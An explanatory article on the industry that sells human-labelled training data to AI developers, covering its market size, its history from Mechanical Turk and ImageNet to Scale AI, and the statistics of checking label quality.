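# The industry that sells human-labelled training data to AI developers

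## What labelled training data is and how large the trade in it has become

Labelled training data consists of examples that people have annotated with the right answer, a judgement of quality or grading criteria, for an AI model to learn from. The companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, buy much of this data from outside firms, which recruit the annotators and organise their work. The trade developed in the 2010s around photographs and street scenes. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the trade has expanded to conversation, computer code and office work, and firms have also recruited annotators with professional training.

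A developer that wants its chatbot to handle medical questions better might order 10,000 graded questions. It would receive a file with a record for each one, containing a question that a patient or bystander might type, a doctor's ideal answer, and a rubric for marking any other answer. The rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some number of points. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge (Dzieza and Field, 2025), describes a medical test that OpenAI built this way and published. When asked about an unresponsive neighbour, a model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. Another 16 criteria apply to that question, and the whole test has nearly 50,000 criteria.

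Such records take a long time to make. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes the work of a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, on a project at Mercor, a supplier that recruits professionals. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours and then went to reviewers. Managers called the buyer only "the client", so Katya never learned whose model she was training.

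People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field that one rubric can easily take ten hours or more. At that pace, 10,000 rubrics would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full time for a year. Surge AI, one of the largest suppliers, advertised $75 to $150 an hour for medical and other specialists in August 2026, according to Contrary Research, which analyses private companies for investors. At $80 an hour, near the bottom of that range, the doctors' pay alone would come to $8 million. Chinese developers buy somewhat different data at broadly similar prices. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour in an app, or 10 to 30 million yuan (roughly $1.5 to $4.4 million) for 10,000 records. Industry insiders told Dzieza and Field that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, so 10,000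 is a modest order.

The developer in this example trains the model and pays the supplier. The supplier recruits and manages the annotators, who may be crowd workers drawing boxes around stop signs or, as here, doctors. If the supplier charges $12 million and pays its annotators $8 million, it keeps $4 million, so its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivery) is one third. If that was all it billed in June, its run rate (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) is $144 million, even if it receives no orders in July.

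### Where human labels enter a model's training

In supervised learning, a developer trains a model on many inputs paired with the right outputs, called labels. If the model outputs "cat" for a photograph labelled "dog", the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that mistake less likely. The aim is to make the total error over all the labelled pairs as small as possible. The labels are the model's only source for the right answers, so it learns the annotators' mistakes too. Crowd workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the large image collections of the early 2010s, earning pennies to label dogs and cats.

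The first stage of training a language model, called pre-training, doesn't require annotators. The model works through a very large body of text and predicts each next word from the words before it. Because the text already contains the correct next word, a developer can use billions of pages that nobody has labelled. The resulting model continues text fluently but is not yet a useful assistant. Given a question about a rash, it may well produce three more questions about rashes, because many web pages contain lists of similar questions.

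Post-training turns this model into one that follows instructions, and it again relies on annotators. Some write the answer that the model should have given, which is supervised learning again, with the question as x and the written answer as y. Others read two answers and choose the better one, which is called a preference comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model on many such choices until it can predict what people would prefer, and then rewards the chatbot whenever this second model scores its answer highly. With a rubric, a specialist writes the criteria once, and the developer can then score any number of attempts against them. Some suppliers also build training environments, which are simulated programs or workplaces where a model attempts tasks and software scores the outcome. Computer code is easy to score automatically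 because it either runs or fails, but no such test exists for a legal brief, so developers pay lawyers to write down what a good one contains.

### Scraped text and licensed archives

Developers also acquire training data in ways that need no annotators, which are separate from the trade in labelled data and priced differently. The cheapest is scraping, the bulk copying of public web pages, which provides most of the raw text for pre-training. Developers usually pay the writers of those pages nothing.

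A developer that licenses data buys access to material that already exists. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp, worth more than $250 million over five years, and Google's with the discussion site Reddit, worth $60 million a year. Most such licences are non-exclusive, so the owner can sell the same archive again at almost no extra cost. Little of the money reaches the people who wrote the material. In 17 of the 24 major deals the paper examines, only the intermediary received payment.

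Labelled data made to order has a different cost structure. The developer either sends material it already holds for annotation or commissions new material. Commissioned work is typically priced like consulting, at the expert's hourly rate plus a markup for the supplier. Another thousand medical rubrics take another ten thousand hours of work. The distinction is not absolute, since Surge also sells ready-made labelled collections, and the Chinese app records come from users who were going about their own affairs. But the large sums in the trade pay for people's time, so a total that combines them with fees for newspaper archives is a poor measure of either business.

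### Estimates of the trade's size

Most deals are private and individually negotiated, so every total is an estimate. Investors and industry insiders gave Dzieza and Field a rough figure of over $10 billion for 2025, the vast majority of it from about five developers. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) repeats Time magazine's figure from the same year, roughly $1 billion for each leading developer. Five developers at that rate would spend $5 billion, about half the other estimate, but a twofold gap is not alarming when both figures are informal guesses about secret and fast-growing budgets.

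Market-research estimates fall both above and below these numbers. The low estimates are a $2.6 billion figure that Contrary Research cites and those in Grand View Research's *Data Collection And Labeling Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* and MarketPublishers' *Global Artificial Intelligence Training Data Services Market Growth* (2026). The high estimates are in Global Info Research's *Global Generative AI Data Annotation Market 2026* (2026), GII's *Data Labeling Solutions and Services* and a second Grand View Research publication, *Data Labeling Solution And Services Market Summary*. Slator's *Data-for-AI Report* gives an estimate in between, as does the lower figure in Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a study that the supplier Scale AI paid for.

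| Source | Year measured | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary Research, citing a market estimate | 2026 | $2.6 billion | Data labelling |
| Grand View Research, first report | 2024 | $3.8 billion | Data collection and labelling |
| MarketPublishers | 2025 | $4.8 billion | Collection, annotation, cleaning and checking services |
| Oxford Economics | 2024 | $8.2–15.1 billion | Annotation and related services |
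| Slator | 2026 | $9.3 billion | Outside spending on datasets, services, platforms and licences |
| Dzieza and Field | 2025 | Over $10 billion | AI developers' spending on training data |
| Global Info Research | 2025 | $15.7 billion | Annotation for generative AI |
| Grand View Research, second report | 2024 | $18.6 billion | Data labelling, in-house and outsourced |
| GII | 2024 | $20.1 billion | Data labelling, in-house and outsourced |

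Definitions explain part of the spread, but not all of it. Slator leaves out the work that developers do with their own staff but includes licensed archives, while GII includes the in-house work. In-house labelling does not explain the gap between Grand View's two reports, because the second attributes 84.6% of its total to outside suppliers. That share is almost $16 billion, four times the figure in the first report. GII's total for the same year is close to Grand View's higher one, but GII's growth rates imply that a little over half of all labelling in 2024 was in-house, compared with Grand View's 15%. Given that disagreement, neither firm has probably measured the total or its parts very well.

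Oxford Economics explains its method, which makes its range easier to judge. The upper figure is the average of published market reports, so it has the same faults as those reports. The lower figure, $8.2 billion, is the sum of the public revenues of companies in the business. It is better evidence, although it includes labelling for uses such as self-driving cars and medical imaging as well as for language models.

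Suppliers' own revenues also show that the lowest estimates are too low. According to Contrary Research, Surge took in $1.2 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million, which together is more than half of Grand View's smaller total for that year. In 2026 Mercor reached a run rate of $2 billion, Handshake (originally a job site for students) $1 billion and micro1, another recruiter of specialists, $500 million. Their combined $3.5 billion exceeds the $2.6 billion estimated for the whole market that year.

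Accounting may explain some of the shortfall. These run rates are gross, so they include the money suppliers pass on to annotators. In the medical example, the developer pays $12 million and the supplier keeps $4 million, so a market estimate based on what suppliers keep would be a third of one based on what developers pay. Developers' payments are the right measure of the trade's size. Slow updating probably matters as well. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Handshake's gross annualised revenue from AI training rose from between $5 million and $10 million to nearly $1 billion in a year. A research firm's report compiled at the start of that year would have missed almost all of that revenue.

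Adding up gross run rates overstates the trade, partly because suppliers buy from one another. In early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, and a developer's payment for their work could then appear in both companies' revenue. A run rate also assumes that every month of the year matches the latest one. Mercor's $2 billion run rate was based on June 2026. Its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, or about $1.2 billion when doubled, according to a financial document relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

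Contrary Research also gives a much larger estimate, $35 billion to $70 billion. It assumes that half of the nearly $700 billion the five largest American cloud companies are investing in 2026 goes on computing, and that data costs 10% to 20% as much as computing. Contrary Research points out that the 10% to 20% ratio comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data. The assumption of half is no sounder, because it applies a share of AI companies' total expenses to the capital spending of cloud companies, which also build data centres for other customers. Nothing in the suppliers' revenues suggests a trade of that size.

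A reasonable estimate of outside spending on labelled data in 2026 is $10 billion, give or take several billion. Slator's $9.3 billion is the most careful published estimate. It includes some licences and software that do not belong in this total, but Slator published it in March, before much of the year's growth. The run rates of Mercor, Handshake, micro1 and Turing, together with the 2024 revenues of Surge and Scale, come to about $6 billion, and dozens of smaller suppliers would add to that. The trade is small compared with the cloud companies' $700 billion of investment.

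Investors value the leading data-labelling companies very highly, although AI researchers long regarded data work as a kind of janitorial chore to be done quickly and cheaply, according to a 2021 study by Google researchers that Dzieza and Field cite. In November 2026 Mercor's chief executive announced a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Meta's purchase of a 49% stake in 2025 valued Scale AI at $29 billion, and Forbes valued Surge, which has never sold shares to outside investors, at about $24 billion. The three valuations total about $73 billion, around seven times what all developers spend on labelled data in a year. Yet the companies depend on a handful of customers and pass much of their revenue on to annotators.

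## How labelling became an outside service, from Mechanical Turk to Scale AI

In the early 2000s, academic groups that needed labelled photographs mostly had a few of their own people label a few thousand pictures. In late 2005 Amazon gave them an alternative by opening Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone could pay strangers to do small jobs, typically for a few cents each.

### Mechanical Turk and ImageNet

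Training data was only one use of Mechanical Turk. Kauffman (2026), who did tasks on the site full time, also lists surveys, content moderation and government work in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. More than 500,000 people signed up to do such tasks. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence" (CNBC, quoted by FlowingData). A programmer could send off a picture and get back a description that seemed to come from a very good algorithm but was written by a person.

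Amazon ran the marketplace, and the customer, whom it called a requester, wrote the instructions, set the price and decided whether to accept the finished work. Amazon automatically approved any work that the requester had not rejected within 30 days. That rule still applied when the site shut on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). This arrangement suited short jobs that were easy to explain. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), a survey of how researchers used such sites, describes most of the tasks as simple ones that took minutes.

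In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began ImageNet, a collection of photographs meant to illustrate most of the nouns in English. Her team took the nouns from WordNet, a database that groups nouns into about 80,000 concepts, and wanted 500 to 1,000 good pictures of each concept. Caltech 101, a widely used collection at the time, covered 101 kinds of object. Many colleagues thought the plan was misguided because they doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many pictures. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

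The team easily found pictures by typing each concept into several search engines, in several languages, and downloaded about 10,000 candidates for each one. Most of the candidates didn't show the concept, so a person had to check every picture. *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (Li, 2010) reports that in the mammal branch of the collection, an average of 26% of the candidates showed the right animal. For walruses, 4% did.

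Li estimated how long that would take. With 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidate pictures for each, three people checking every picture and a speed of two pictures a second, the work would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 83 years.

The team first tried using undergraduates, then considered letting software do part of the sorting. *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017) explains that a machine-sorted collection could only be as good as the best algorithms of the time. (Li publishes under her first name, and Jia Deng was her doctoral student.) Li wanted the collection to lead to better algorithms. In the summer of 2008 the team found Mechanical Turk, where hundreds of people could work at once. With 100 people working at all times, 19 years of work would take about ten weeks.

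Each worker saw a page of candidate pictures with a definition of the concept and clicked on the ones that matched. ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories as of August 2014. Fei-Fei and Deng put the workforce at 49,000 people from 167 countries.

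The labels were also accurate. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) reports that a separate group of people checked 80 randomly chosen categories and found 99.7% of the images correct. This figure measures precision, the share of accepted images that really show the object, so it doesn't count good images that workers wrongly rejected. Those mistakes are less serious for a training set, since the search engines could supply more images.

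That accuracy took the researchers a lot of work. Some workers did not read the definitions, which mattered because WordNet includes unfamiliar senses of familiar words. One of its entries for "keyboard" is a rack of hooks for hanging keys. Li's team therefore added a quiz on the definition. It also collected several votes on each picture and wrote a program that asked for more votes in harder categories. Two votes in favour and none against made a picture 97% likely to show a cat, but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat. A company that wanted its own ImageNet would have needed people who could design all this, as well as money for the workers.

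### How deep learning created customers

From 2010 the ImageNet team ran a yearly contest in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. The first contest used 1,461,406 images, compared with 19,737 that year in PASCAL VOC, an older contest. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers. The network learned its features from the labelled examples, while most rival programs relied on visual features, such as edges and textures, that researchers had chosen by hand.

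Other entrants switched to the same approach. The contest usually measured programs by their error rate, the share of photographs for which a program's five best guesses did not include the right answer. The lowest error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016, according to Fei-Fei and Deng. A person who tried the same test got 5.1% wrong.

A network that learns its own features needs a great many examples. Fortune's *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (2016) gives typical amounts as hundreds of thousands of images or years' worth of recorded speech. A 2017 study by Sun and colleagues, quoted by Fei-Fei and Deng, found that performance on vision tasks rose by a similar amount each time the training data grew tenfold. On that pattern, a company that gained a few points of accuracy by going from 10,000 examples to 100,000 would have to order another 900,000 to gain the next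 few points.

ImageNet was free, but it could not meet this demand. It had 147 categories of dog, but its labels didn't cover how a road junction looks through a windscreen or whether a shop's shelf needs restocking. A company building a product had to label pictures from its own cameras, and repeat the work when the cameras or the product changed.

By 2015 the demand for labelled data was visible. *Why 2015 Was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a Bloomberg article, reports that Google had gone from occasional use of deep learning in 2012 to thousands of projects. It also reports that CrowdFlower, a San Francisco company that sold labelled data, had seen a "dramatic uptick" in the amount that businesses requested. CrowdFlower had an interest in saying so, but its claim is consistent with Google's growing use of deep learning.

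### The first suppliers

Li's 2010 slides list CrowdFlower, under its original name, Dolores Labs, as ImageNet's partner on Mechanical Turk. CrowdFlower sold software similar to what Li's team had built for itself. The software split a job into small tasks, sent them to large online crowds, added questions with known answers to catch careless workers, and combined the responses. Customers still had to design the job. The company renamed itself Figure Eight in 2018, and Appen bought it in 2019.

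Appen started in Sydney in 1996, selling recordings and transcripts to companies building speech recognition, and later recruited people working from home to judge whether search results were relevant. By the time it bought Figure Eight, it handled almost every kind of data. The Nation's *The Very Human Labor That Powers Artificial Intelligence* lists images, text, speech, audio and video, and names Amazon, Microsoft and Adobe among its customers.

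Lionbridge, an American translation company, already had contractors in many countries who could write and judge text in their own languages, so it also sold search ratings, recordings and labelled text to technology companies. The Canadian company Telus bought this part of the business at the end of 2020.

Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource, to give people in poor communities paid digital work. It trained its workers and employed them in offices, many of them in East Africa, where supervisors could correct mistakes in person. This made it slower to expand than an online crowd, but better suited to long, fiddly jobs such as tracing the outlines of objects in street scenes.

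Some of the largest buyers, such as Google and Facebook, had long kept large teams of their own and did much of their labelling without these companies. Smaller firms with unusual data, such as satellite, drone and self-driving companies, were spending "a fortune" on hiring and training large temporary workforces, according to Y Combinator's *CrowdAI Builds Smarter Image Recognition* (2016), an interview with the founders of a start-up that offered to take over the work. The founders were describing their own potential customers, so "a fortune" may be an exaggeration, but Scale AI soon found many customers with the same problem.

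### Scale AI's start as an "API for human labor"

Alexandr Wang, 19, and Lucy Guo, 21, founded Scale AI in 2016 at Y Combinator, an investor that puts small sums into many new companies. They had arrived with a plan for an app that found doctors and booked appointments. In Sonny's *Interview with Lucy Guo the COO and Co-Founder of Scale!*, Guo recalls that they spent all their time phoning doctors and had none left to develop the app. They wished for an API (a set of commands that one program uses to request something from another) that would have a person make the calls.

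They built that instead. A customer added a line of code to its software, and whenever the code ran, one of Scale's contractors did the task and returned the result. In Y Combinator's *Scale is an API for human labor* (July 2016), the founders suggest using the service for content moderation, extracting data from documents and scheduling appointments. Eleven companies, including the home-design site Houzz, were testing it when it was three weeks old, according to Turing Post, a newsletter about AI.

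The founders presented Scale as a better Mechanical Turk. Wang told Y Combinator that 40% of Mechanical Turk's results were spam, because nobody tested the workers, and that customers had to send each task to several people and pick the most common answer. Scale tested its contractors and paid them by the hour, so they had less reason to rush. It promised customers a single answer they could trust, within minutes rather than the hours Mechanical Turk took.

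Wang was selling a competitor to Mechanical Turk and gave no source for the 40%. The API was not a new idea either, though the slogan implied it was. In *Scale*, a report for the research firm Sacra, Asplund credits Mechanical Turk with turning human labour, a decade earlier, into something programmers could call on. ImageNet had also shown that the Mechanical Turk crowd could produce very accurate labels. But getting them had taken Li's team a lot of effort, and most companies did not want to become experts in managing a crowd, which Scale offered to do for them.

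Training data was a minor theme at this stage. Scale's contractors would first do tasks in place of AI, and only later help train it. When Y Combinator asked why the time was right, Guo pointed to the popularity of chatbots. Companies did not yet have enough data for their algorithms, she said, so they were using people to do many of the tasks they claimed "AI" was performing.

In an interview with The Business of Business after Scale's funding round of December 2020, Wang told another story about the company's origin. He said he had wanted a camera in his fridge that would tell him what to buy, but had no labelled pictures to train it on, and concluded that data was the bottleneck for the whole field. Both stories may be true, but the interviews from 2016 suggest that Scale started as a general outsourcing company and later found out which customers had the most work to outsource.

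Scale added image recognition in September 2016 and audio transcription that December, according to Product Hunt's *Scale*. For a while it pursued both images and business documents, but neither took off, according to Turing Post. It then dropped documents to concentrate on images and sensor data. The founders went to a computer vision conference and walked from booth to booth with a demonstration on a laptop. Product Hunt dates Scale's launch of a service for self-driving cars to June 2017, and one for three-dimensional data to February 2018. Scale was not the first to notice self-driving companies, as CrowdAI had been working with them since at least August 2016.

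### Labelling a lidar frame

Most self-driving cars of the period carried a lidar, a spinning device that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distance. Each turn produces a frame, a cloud of perhaps 100,000 points in space. The points show where a surface is, but not its colour or what object it belongs to. A nearby car appears as a dense L-shaped patch, because the laser reaches only the two sides facing it. A pedestrian 60 metres away may appear as a dozen scattered points.

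The annotator opens the point cloud in a program that can rotate it, next to photographs that the car's cameras took at the same moment. The annotator spots a likely object in the cloud, confirms in the photographs that it is, say, a van, and places a three-dimensional box around it. The box needs seven numbers: three for its position, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction it faces. The annotator checks the fit from above, from the side and from behind. Because the far side of the van is hidden, the annotator estimates the van's length partly from how long such vans usually are.

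The van also needs a box in the next frame, a tenth of a second later, with the same identity number so that the model can learn how vans move. The box must stay the same size from frame to frame, even when a lorry hides half of the van. The customer's instructions settle many smaller questions, such as whether a cyclist and a bicycle are one object or two, and what to do about a person sitting in a parked car with the door open.

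Twenty seconds of driving recorded at ten frames a second is 200 frames. If each frame contains 30 objects, labellers have to draw 6,000 boxes, which takes 100 hours at a minute per box.

A general crowd was poorly suited to such work. A newcomer on Mechanical Turk could learn to pick out cats in a minute or two, but needed special software and a good deal of practice to fit boxes to point clouds. Few people would put in that practice for a job that might vanish the next day. Voting was also much less useful than it was for yes-or-no questions such as whether a picture shows a cat. Ten people fitting a box to the same van produce ten slightly different boxes, and somebody with experience has to decide which is right. Carmakers also had reason to keep their recordings off an open website, where competitors could learn from the footage what the carmakers' sensors could see.

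Carmakers could hire and train their own annotators, and some did. But the amount of work rose and fell with each round of test drives, which made a permanent staff expensive. A supplier with several carmakers as customers could move trained annotators from one customer's projects to another's.

### What Scale added to the crowd

Scale recruited its workers through a subsidiary called Remotasks, which had its own website. *Scale AI*, a 2025 profile by Sawhney, Maini and Schultz for Contrary Research, puts the workforce at 240,000 people in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. The number was probably lower in 2020, and such totals may include people who rarely work. Anyone could apply, as on Mechanical Turk, but new workers had to go through training for a particular project, and the platform kept testing them after they started. Carmakers sent their recordings to Scale and got labelled files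 back, without ever dealing with the workers.

Scale's software cut a recording into frames and labelled the objects it recognised with confidence, according to an essay in Not Boring, a newsletter whose writer had invested in Scale. People handled the unclear objects, and then more software and human reviewers checked the result before it went to the customer. Turing Post adds that an annotator could click once in the middle of a car and the program would trace its outline, which cut jobs from hours to a couple of minutes.

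Li's team had rejected machine labelling because the labels could be no better than the machine that produced them. Scale avoided the worst of that problem by having people correct the software's labels. It then trained its own software on these corrections, so that the software could label more on the next job. In the 2016 interview, Wang expected this to automate 90% of requests, leaving people to handle the grey areas.

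It is unclear how close Scale got to that figure by 2020. Its workforce remained very large, which suggests that a lot of labelling still needed people. But the software did lower costs somewhat. Asplund puts Scale's gross margin above 50%, compared with 24% for Appen, and credits both the software and the narrow focus on self-driving cars.

Scale also took on more responsibility for the result than Amazon did. A Mechanical Turk requester who received bad labels could refuse to pay for them, but then had to start again. For its largest customers, Scale appointed managers to set up each project and signed service-level agreements, contracts that commit a supplier to measurable standards of, for example, accuracy or delivery time. An engineer planning to retrain a model on a certain date could expect to have the data by then, and could complain to Scale if it was late. Scale charged by the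 amount of data it labelled, so its revenue grew as its customers' cars drove more.

By August 2018 Scale's customers included Lyft, Zoox, nuTonomy, General Motors and GM's self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. Scale named them in a funding announcement quoted by Not Boring, and wrote that it had labelled more than 200,000 miles of driving. The mileage is hard to interpret because a customer may want every frame of a recording labelled or only one in fifty. The customer list is more informative, because it shows that companies competing to build the same product were all willing to give their recordings to the same supplier.

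Scale then gained customers in other industries. OpenAI and Airbnb were customers by 2019, and Toyota, Samsung, Pinterest and the delivery company DoorDash joined them over the next two years. In 2020 the US Army awarded Scale a contract worth about $91 million. Self-driving companies remained its largest group of customers.

Not Boring puts Scale's annual revenue run rate at $100 million in the third quarter of 2020. The writer has a stake in the company, which is a reason for caution, but later figures support the number. Asplund estimates that Scale's revenue grew 61% in 2022 to about $290 million, which implies roughly $180 million in 2021 and makes a $100 million run rate plausible for late 2020. According to Turing Post, the run rate had doubled in a year and the company was breaking even.

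## How a batch of labelled data is produced and checked

Most suppliers follow much the same steps to produce labelled data, whether annotators are drawing boxes around vans or judging a chatbot's answers. For example, a developer that wants its chatbot to recognise abuse might ask a supplier to mark 20,000 online comments as hostile or not hostile.

### From the specification to the pilot batch

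The developer begins with a specification of what the labels mean, how many it needs, by when, and how many errors it will accept. Mistakes in the specification are hard to catch because every later check compares the labels with it. A developer that wants to detect threats but orders 20,000 labels for "hostile" comments will get labels that meet the specification but don't separate threats from other hostile comments.

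The next step is to write the guidelines, a document of definitions and worked examples. Annotators need to know, for example, whether to label a rude joke between friends as hostile, or a comment that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. No document covers every case, and annotators make up their own rules for the cases it leaves out. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) therefore recommends labelling a small batch, evaluating it, correcting whatever went wrong, and repeating until the quality is good enough. However, a new rule can make earlier labels wrong, and somebody then has to find and redo them.

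The supplier then recruits annotators and tests them. Surge's applicants take tests that mimic the job, according to Contrary Research. *Launch a batch*, Scale AI's guide to its self-service product Rapid, describes a hidden test. New annotators read the instructions and do some practice tasks. The next few tasks look like ordinary work but are the test, and Scale removes low scorers from the project. Such tests only measure how well an annotator agrees with whoever wrote the answers, and they don't show whether an applicant had help.

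Before the main order, the supplier runs a pilot. Scale AI's *Calibration Workflow* suggests about 20 items, which take a few hours. Annotators label the items and comment on the instructions, and the customer then marks their work. Scale advises customers not to go further until the score is at least 80%.

A pilot this small is good for finding confusing instructions but poor for measuring accuracy. If 16 of 20 labels are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If 1% of the 20,000 comments use unusual slang, the pilot has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

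### Production, review and rework

In production, Rapid's customers send up to 5,000 tasks at a time. The supplier mixes in gold tasks, whose answers it already knows. Scale AI's *Production Workflow* recommends having at least 30 gold tasks and adding new ones every week, because annotators who learn to recognise them can be careful only on those. Scale automatically removes anyone whose score falls below a threshold.

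A second annotator may then review the work. Scale promotes its better annotators to reviewer and demotes reviewers whose performance drops. It also tests whether reviewers correct known mistakes placed in a task. Review is the main safeguard for written work such as ideal answers and rubrics, because two good answers to the same question may be worded so differently that they can't be checked by majority vote. But approving a task takes less effort than correcting it, so a reviewer in a hurry may let a plausible but flawed answer through.

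The developer checks a sample of the labels on delivery. Suppose it checks 100 of 20,000 comments and finds five wrong labels. Its best estimate is that 1,000 labels in the batch are wrong, but the true number could be anywhere from about 400 to 2,200. Klie and colleagues found that people who build datasets often check too few examples to draw a sound conclusion.

The developer can send the order back for rework. If the supplier corrects only the five mistakes in the sample, about 995 others remain. The supplier needs to find the cause, such as one careless annotator or one ambiguous rule, and redo everything it affected. If the cause is an ambiguous rule, the two companies may also disagree about who should pay for the rework, since the annotators followed the guidelines.

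### Majority votes and shared mistakes

For a yes-or-no question, a supplier can pay several people to label each comment and keep the most common answer. If annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three annotators in a group are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. Across the order's 20,000 comments, one label per comment would leave 4,000 mistakes, three would leave about 2,080 and five about 1,160. The first two extra labels prevent about twice as many mistakes as the next two, at the same cost.

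An early experiment confirmed that extra votes help. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, had Mechanical Turk workers do five language tasks for which expert answers already existed, and collected ten answers per item. In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for anger, joy and other emotions. Overall, the average score from four workers matched the quality of one expert, measured by how closely each followed other experts' scores. The number of workers needed varied a lot by emotion. Two were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but ten were not enough for fear.

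The 7,000 emotion scores cost $2 in total. O'Connor worked at Dolores Labs (later CrowdFlower), which had an interest in showing that crowds were good enough, but the team published its data so that others could check. The tasks all had fixed choices or numerical answers, so the result is little help in estimating how many amateurs it would take to replace a doctor who writes rubrics.

Votes help much less when annotators misunderstand the same things. Suppose that 10% of the comments contain sarcasm that every annotator takes literally. If each annotator is still right on 80% of all comments, they must be right on about 89% of the others. Extra votes improve accuracy only on those other comments.

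| Votes per comment | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, 10% of comments misread by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |

Even a thousand votes per comment would not raise the figures in the last column above 90%. Worse, the annotators are unanimous on the sarcastic comments, so those labels look like the most reliable in the file.

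Annotators can mislabel text when they don't know the culture it comes from. Contrary Research reports that Google sent the Reddit posts in GoEmotions, its collection of posts labelled by emotion, to workers in India, who labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. In 2022, people familiar with American internet culture relabelled the collection for Surge and judged 30% of the original labels badly wrong. Surge sells more expensive labelling and so benefits from a high error rate, but the examples are convincing. Recruiting more annotators with the same background would not have corrected these errors.

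Suppliers also look at how often annotators agree, because frequent disagreement suggests careless work or unclear guidelines. Some agreement is luck, and a measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each call half the comments hostile at random, they will agree on about half of them. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, meaning they achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance. The correction matters most when one label is rare. If each annotator marks only 5% of comments as hostile, they will agree on 90.5% by chance, so 92% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are accurate, because annotators who share a misunderstanding will also agree.

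### Finding out which annotators are reliable

Gold tasks compare annotators' labels with known answers rather than with each other. They can therefore expose a mistake that annotators share, unless whoever wrote the gold answers made it too.

They are also good at catching people who guess. Someone who guesses on ten yes-or-no tasks has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right, because of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses, one has no mistakes and ten have a single mistake. But an honest annotator who is right 80% of the time would reach a pass mark of nine only 38% of the time.

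A longer test is fairer. With 30 gold tasks and a pass mark of 22, fewer than 1% of guessers pass, compared with 87% of annotators who are right 80% of the time. But if 200 annotators each do 30 gold tasks, the supplier has to pay for 6,000 judgements that add no new labels to the order.

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone, without any known answers. A program can start by assuming that the majority is right about every comment. It counts how often each annotator disagrees with these provisional answers, separately for hostile and harmless comments, because some people see insults too readily and others miss them. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to annotators with better records. This changes some answers, and therefore the records, so the program repeats both steps until the results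 settle.

In a simple version of weighted voting, an annotator who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2 and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% annotator outvotes five 60% annotators. Someone who guesses gets zero. Snow and colleagues tried a variant that calculated the weights from gold answers, and it beat plain majority voting by about four percentage points on one task and three on another.

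The Dawid–Skene method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If nine out of ten miss the sarcasm in a set of comments, the method rates the tenth as unreliable and gives less weight to the only person who understood the comments. Few projects use such methods. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found that most of those that had to settle disagreements between annotators used a majority vote. They found reports of a statistical method like Dawid–Skene for only three datasets, and rated quality control as subpar in 30% of the papers. Suppliers rarely publish their methods, and may do better or worse.

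### Annotators who use AI

An annotator who pastes the task into a chatbot can get past most of these checks. The chatbot will probably pass the gold tasks. If several annotators use the same chatbot, they will make the same mistakes, and those mistakes will pass a majority vote. The developer then pays the price of human work for the output of a model, possibly a competitor's.

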